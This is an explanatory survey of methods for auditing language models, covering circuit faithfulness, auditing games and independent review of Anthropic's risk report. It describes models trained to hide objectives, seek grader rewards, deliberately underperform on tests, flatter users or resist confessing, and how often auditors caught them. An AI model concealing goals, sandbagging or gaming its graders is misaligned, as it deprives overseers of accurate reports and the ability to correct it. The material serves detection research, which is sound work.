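A circuit can look faithful or unfaithful depending on how the auditor removes the rest of the model. *CircuitKIT* (2026) gives an example from Llama 3.2 1B, where EAP-IG kept 371 of 528 components for the names task. The circuit scored a perfect 1.00 when the other components took values from a corrupted prompt, but only 0.35 when they were set to zero. Zeros can be unrealistic, so the lower score doesn't prove that the circuit is missing something. But a faithfulness score is of little use unless the auditor also reports how they removed the other components.

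The circuit an auditor finds also depends on the prompts. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a simple copying task. They varied only how common the words were and repeated each search three times. The circuits for rare and common words had different connections, but this may not mean that the model handles the words differently. Each circuit also worked on the other words, and in all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance.

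Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers to use two separate mechanisms, which the tests distinguished. They conclude that ACDC picks one of many interchangeable circuits, much as Méloux and colleagues found in tiny networks. Bayat Makou's group also found that a common shortcut, keeping all the outgoing connections of each chosen component, can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

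Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, scores every connection instead of choosing a subset. Each connection's score in this "soft circuit" is the average change in performance when the auditor ablates that connection alone. Computing the scores takes polynomial time and requires no cutoff, but this method also misses connections that matter only in combination.

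Sun then compares the rankings of connections across related tasks. The order of two numbers does not affect their sum, but in Gemma 2 2B, adding a long number to a short one produced a noticeably different ranking from adding a short number to a long one. The model's accuracy also differed, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points. An auditor could therefore use unstable circuits as a warning that good results on one kind of input may not carry over to another.

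### Can auditors find a planted behaviour?

Circuit benchmarks measure how well an explanation fits a chosen task. In auditing games, one team plants a behaviour and another tries to find it without knowing what to look for.

In a 2025 game at Anthropic, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue high scores from the system that graded it, and to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained, and three found the objective. The successful teams had the weights and the training data, and they used sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the data. The fourth team could only query the model. Because the successful teams had several advantages at once, the game doesn't show how much access to the model's internals helped them.

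In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested each set of auditing tools separately. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.

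The agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by using another AI model to write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Internal tools helped on some models but did worse than conversation alone on those with the strongest training against confessing. One internal tool, which pushed the model's activations towards honesty, cut the success rate to 22.3% because the model started reporting faults it didn't have.

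Internal tools did sometimes reveal behaviours that conversation missed. One model was sceptical of AI regulation only when it discussed specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs by conversation, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 15 with the text-completion tool. In other cases the autoencoder identified the right topic but the agent failed to follow it up, so a more capable agent might do better with the same tool. The results also depend on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Text completion worked best on models that had learned the behaviour from documents, which resemble the text the tool produces.

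Human auditors did poorly in a game at the UK AI Security Institute. They searched for models that deliberately underperform on tests (Taylor, Black et al., 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). Two of the five models did so, and the other three were decoys with odd habits, such as using double negatives. After 160 person-hours with prompts and probes (simple classifiers that read activations), the auditors had classified one model correctly. The probes correctly flagged one model, but the decoys' habits also triggered them.

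The auditors' score rose to two out of five after they were allowed to train the models. Training on a single correct answer restored full performance in every model that had been underperforming. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so it was better at removing underperformance than detecting it.

### Do internal methods beat simpler ones?

A tool that inspects a model's internals can look useful merely because the auditor hasn't tried asking the model. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this with 720 small models, each trained to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. A rule might depend on three of ten facts about a car. Some models explained their rule truthfully, some gave no explanation, and some gave a false one. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others.

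When the model's explanations were true, asking for them worked at least as well as any internal method. When they were missing or false, gradient methods improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, which builds attribution graphs, gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that gradients tracked which facts drove the decision, while most other tools mainly reflected which facts the prompt contained.

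Planted behaviours may be a poor guide to natural ones, so Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied mistakes and oddities that arise without special training. In one case, Gemma 3 27B was given a short program that calls randomNum(10, 2) and answered that the call returns values from 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. The error appeared in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it appeared in one response, which suggests that the names caused the error. An AI agent runs this kind of investigation for about $1 to $2.

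Karvonen and colleagues then asked other agents to predict the effects of such edits. Agents with access to sparse autoencoders or to two tools that describe activations in words did no better than agents that only read the conversation. The tools' output often included both the cause and the behaviour, but when the researchers checked one tool, its output explicitly linked the two for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. An auditor who only reads activations therefore faces much the same problem as one with activation logs.

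The experiment left out patching and steering because they could have come close to revealing the answers. It is therefore evidence against relying on activation readings alone, but little evidence about interventions. How much internal tools help also depends on the behaviour. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), which uses medical models with planted biases, all three internal tools helped auditors find racial bias, but steering made age bias harder to find.

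So far, well-designed behavioural tests have usually matched or beaten internal methods in these exercises. Auditors can sensibly start with behavioural tests and use internal methods to find further leads and check the model's self-reports.

### Auditing models in use

Nobody knows the right answer in an audit of a real model, so developers combine several kinds of evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have pervasive, severe misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about. It draws on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the actual training process and an assessment of the models' behaviour and alignment. It separately considers misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, and acknowledges that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects.

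METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low. Their main reason was that the models weren't capable enough, and they gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

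This conclusion is much weaker than a finding that the models have no hidden objectives, and it may not hold for more capable models. The review also relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report, so the reviewers could judge whether an argument followed from the evidence but couldn't look for evidence that Anthropic had missed. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review, although it made no redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that a METR team has since begun receiving access similar to an employee's.

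### Is mechanism the wrong target?

Some critics think auditors should give up on detailed mechanisms. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) compares a language model to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracking individual molecules. A model's weights can take up terabytes, so an explanation that a person can hold in mind has to leave out almost everything, including unusual cases, where dangerous failures are most likely. The essay also cites the poor record of mechanistic research. In one project, researchers spent months on a circuit in a 70-billion-parameter model, but their explanation worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

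The essay recommends studying patterns of activity across many neurons, which researchers can use to detect or change traits such as honesty. But these methods have had trouble in auditing games too. The honesty steering in AuditBench and the probes in the sandbagging game both produced false alarms.

Mueller and colleagues are more optimistic about mechanisms, because their benchmark separates good methods from bad ones and shows progress. An auditor also rarely needs to explain a whole model. A narrow explanation can even predict an unusual case. For example, Gao and colleagues used a circuit to predict that their model would make mistakes on long lists. The critics' argument is strongest against trying to summarise everything a large model might do, and much weaker against using a mechanism to answer one specific question.

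### A practical procedure

An auditor who wants to know how a model refuses requests for help with chemical weapons can take the following steps to keep the work manageable and make clear what the result covers.

1. **State the question, its coverage and the access.** "Which connections are enough to reproduce the refusals on these 500 prompts?" is a local question that an auditor with the weights can investigate. "Will the model ever help?" is a global one, and a circuit for the 500 prompts won't answer it.

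2. **Try behavioural tests first.** Varied prompts and small edits may reveal the cause cheaply. They also give the auditor a baseline for judging whether internal tools add anything.

3. **Choose a tractable version of the question.** The auditor could use EAP-IG to rank 100,000 connections, keep the top 2,000, and prune those one at a time. With 100 prompts, the pruning takes about 200,000 runs. The result will be a working circuit, though probably not the smallest.

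4. **Fix the settings in advance and repeat the search.** The score, the threshold and the type of ablation can all change the circuit. Connections that appear in most searches, using different samples of prompts, are more trustworthy than those that appear in one.

5. **Test the explanation on new prompts and new interventions.** The auditor should run the circuit alone, remove it from the full model, and try a type of ablation that the search didn't use. If the circuit and the model agree on 3,000 new prompts drawn at random, the auditor can be 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than about 1 in 1,000 prompts of that kind.

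6. **Report what the search left out.** This includes groups of connections that the auditor never tested together, kinds of prompts missing from the sample, and anything the replacement network fails to represent. If the auditor reports finding no hidden behaviour, the report should also say how often the same search finds one that somebody has planted.
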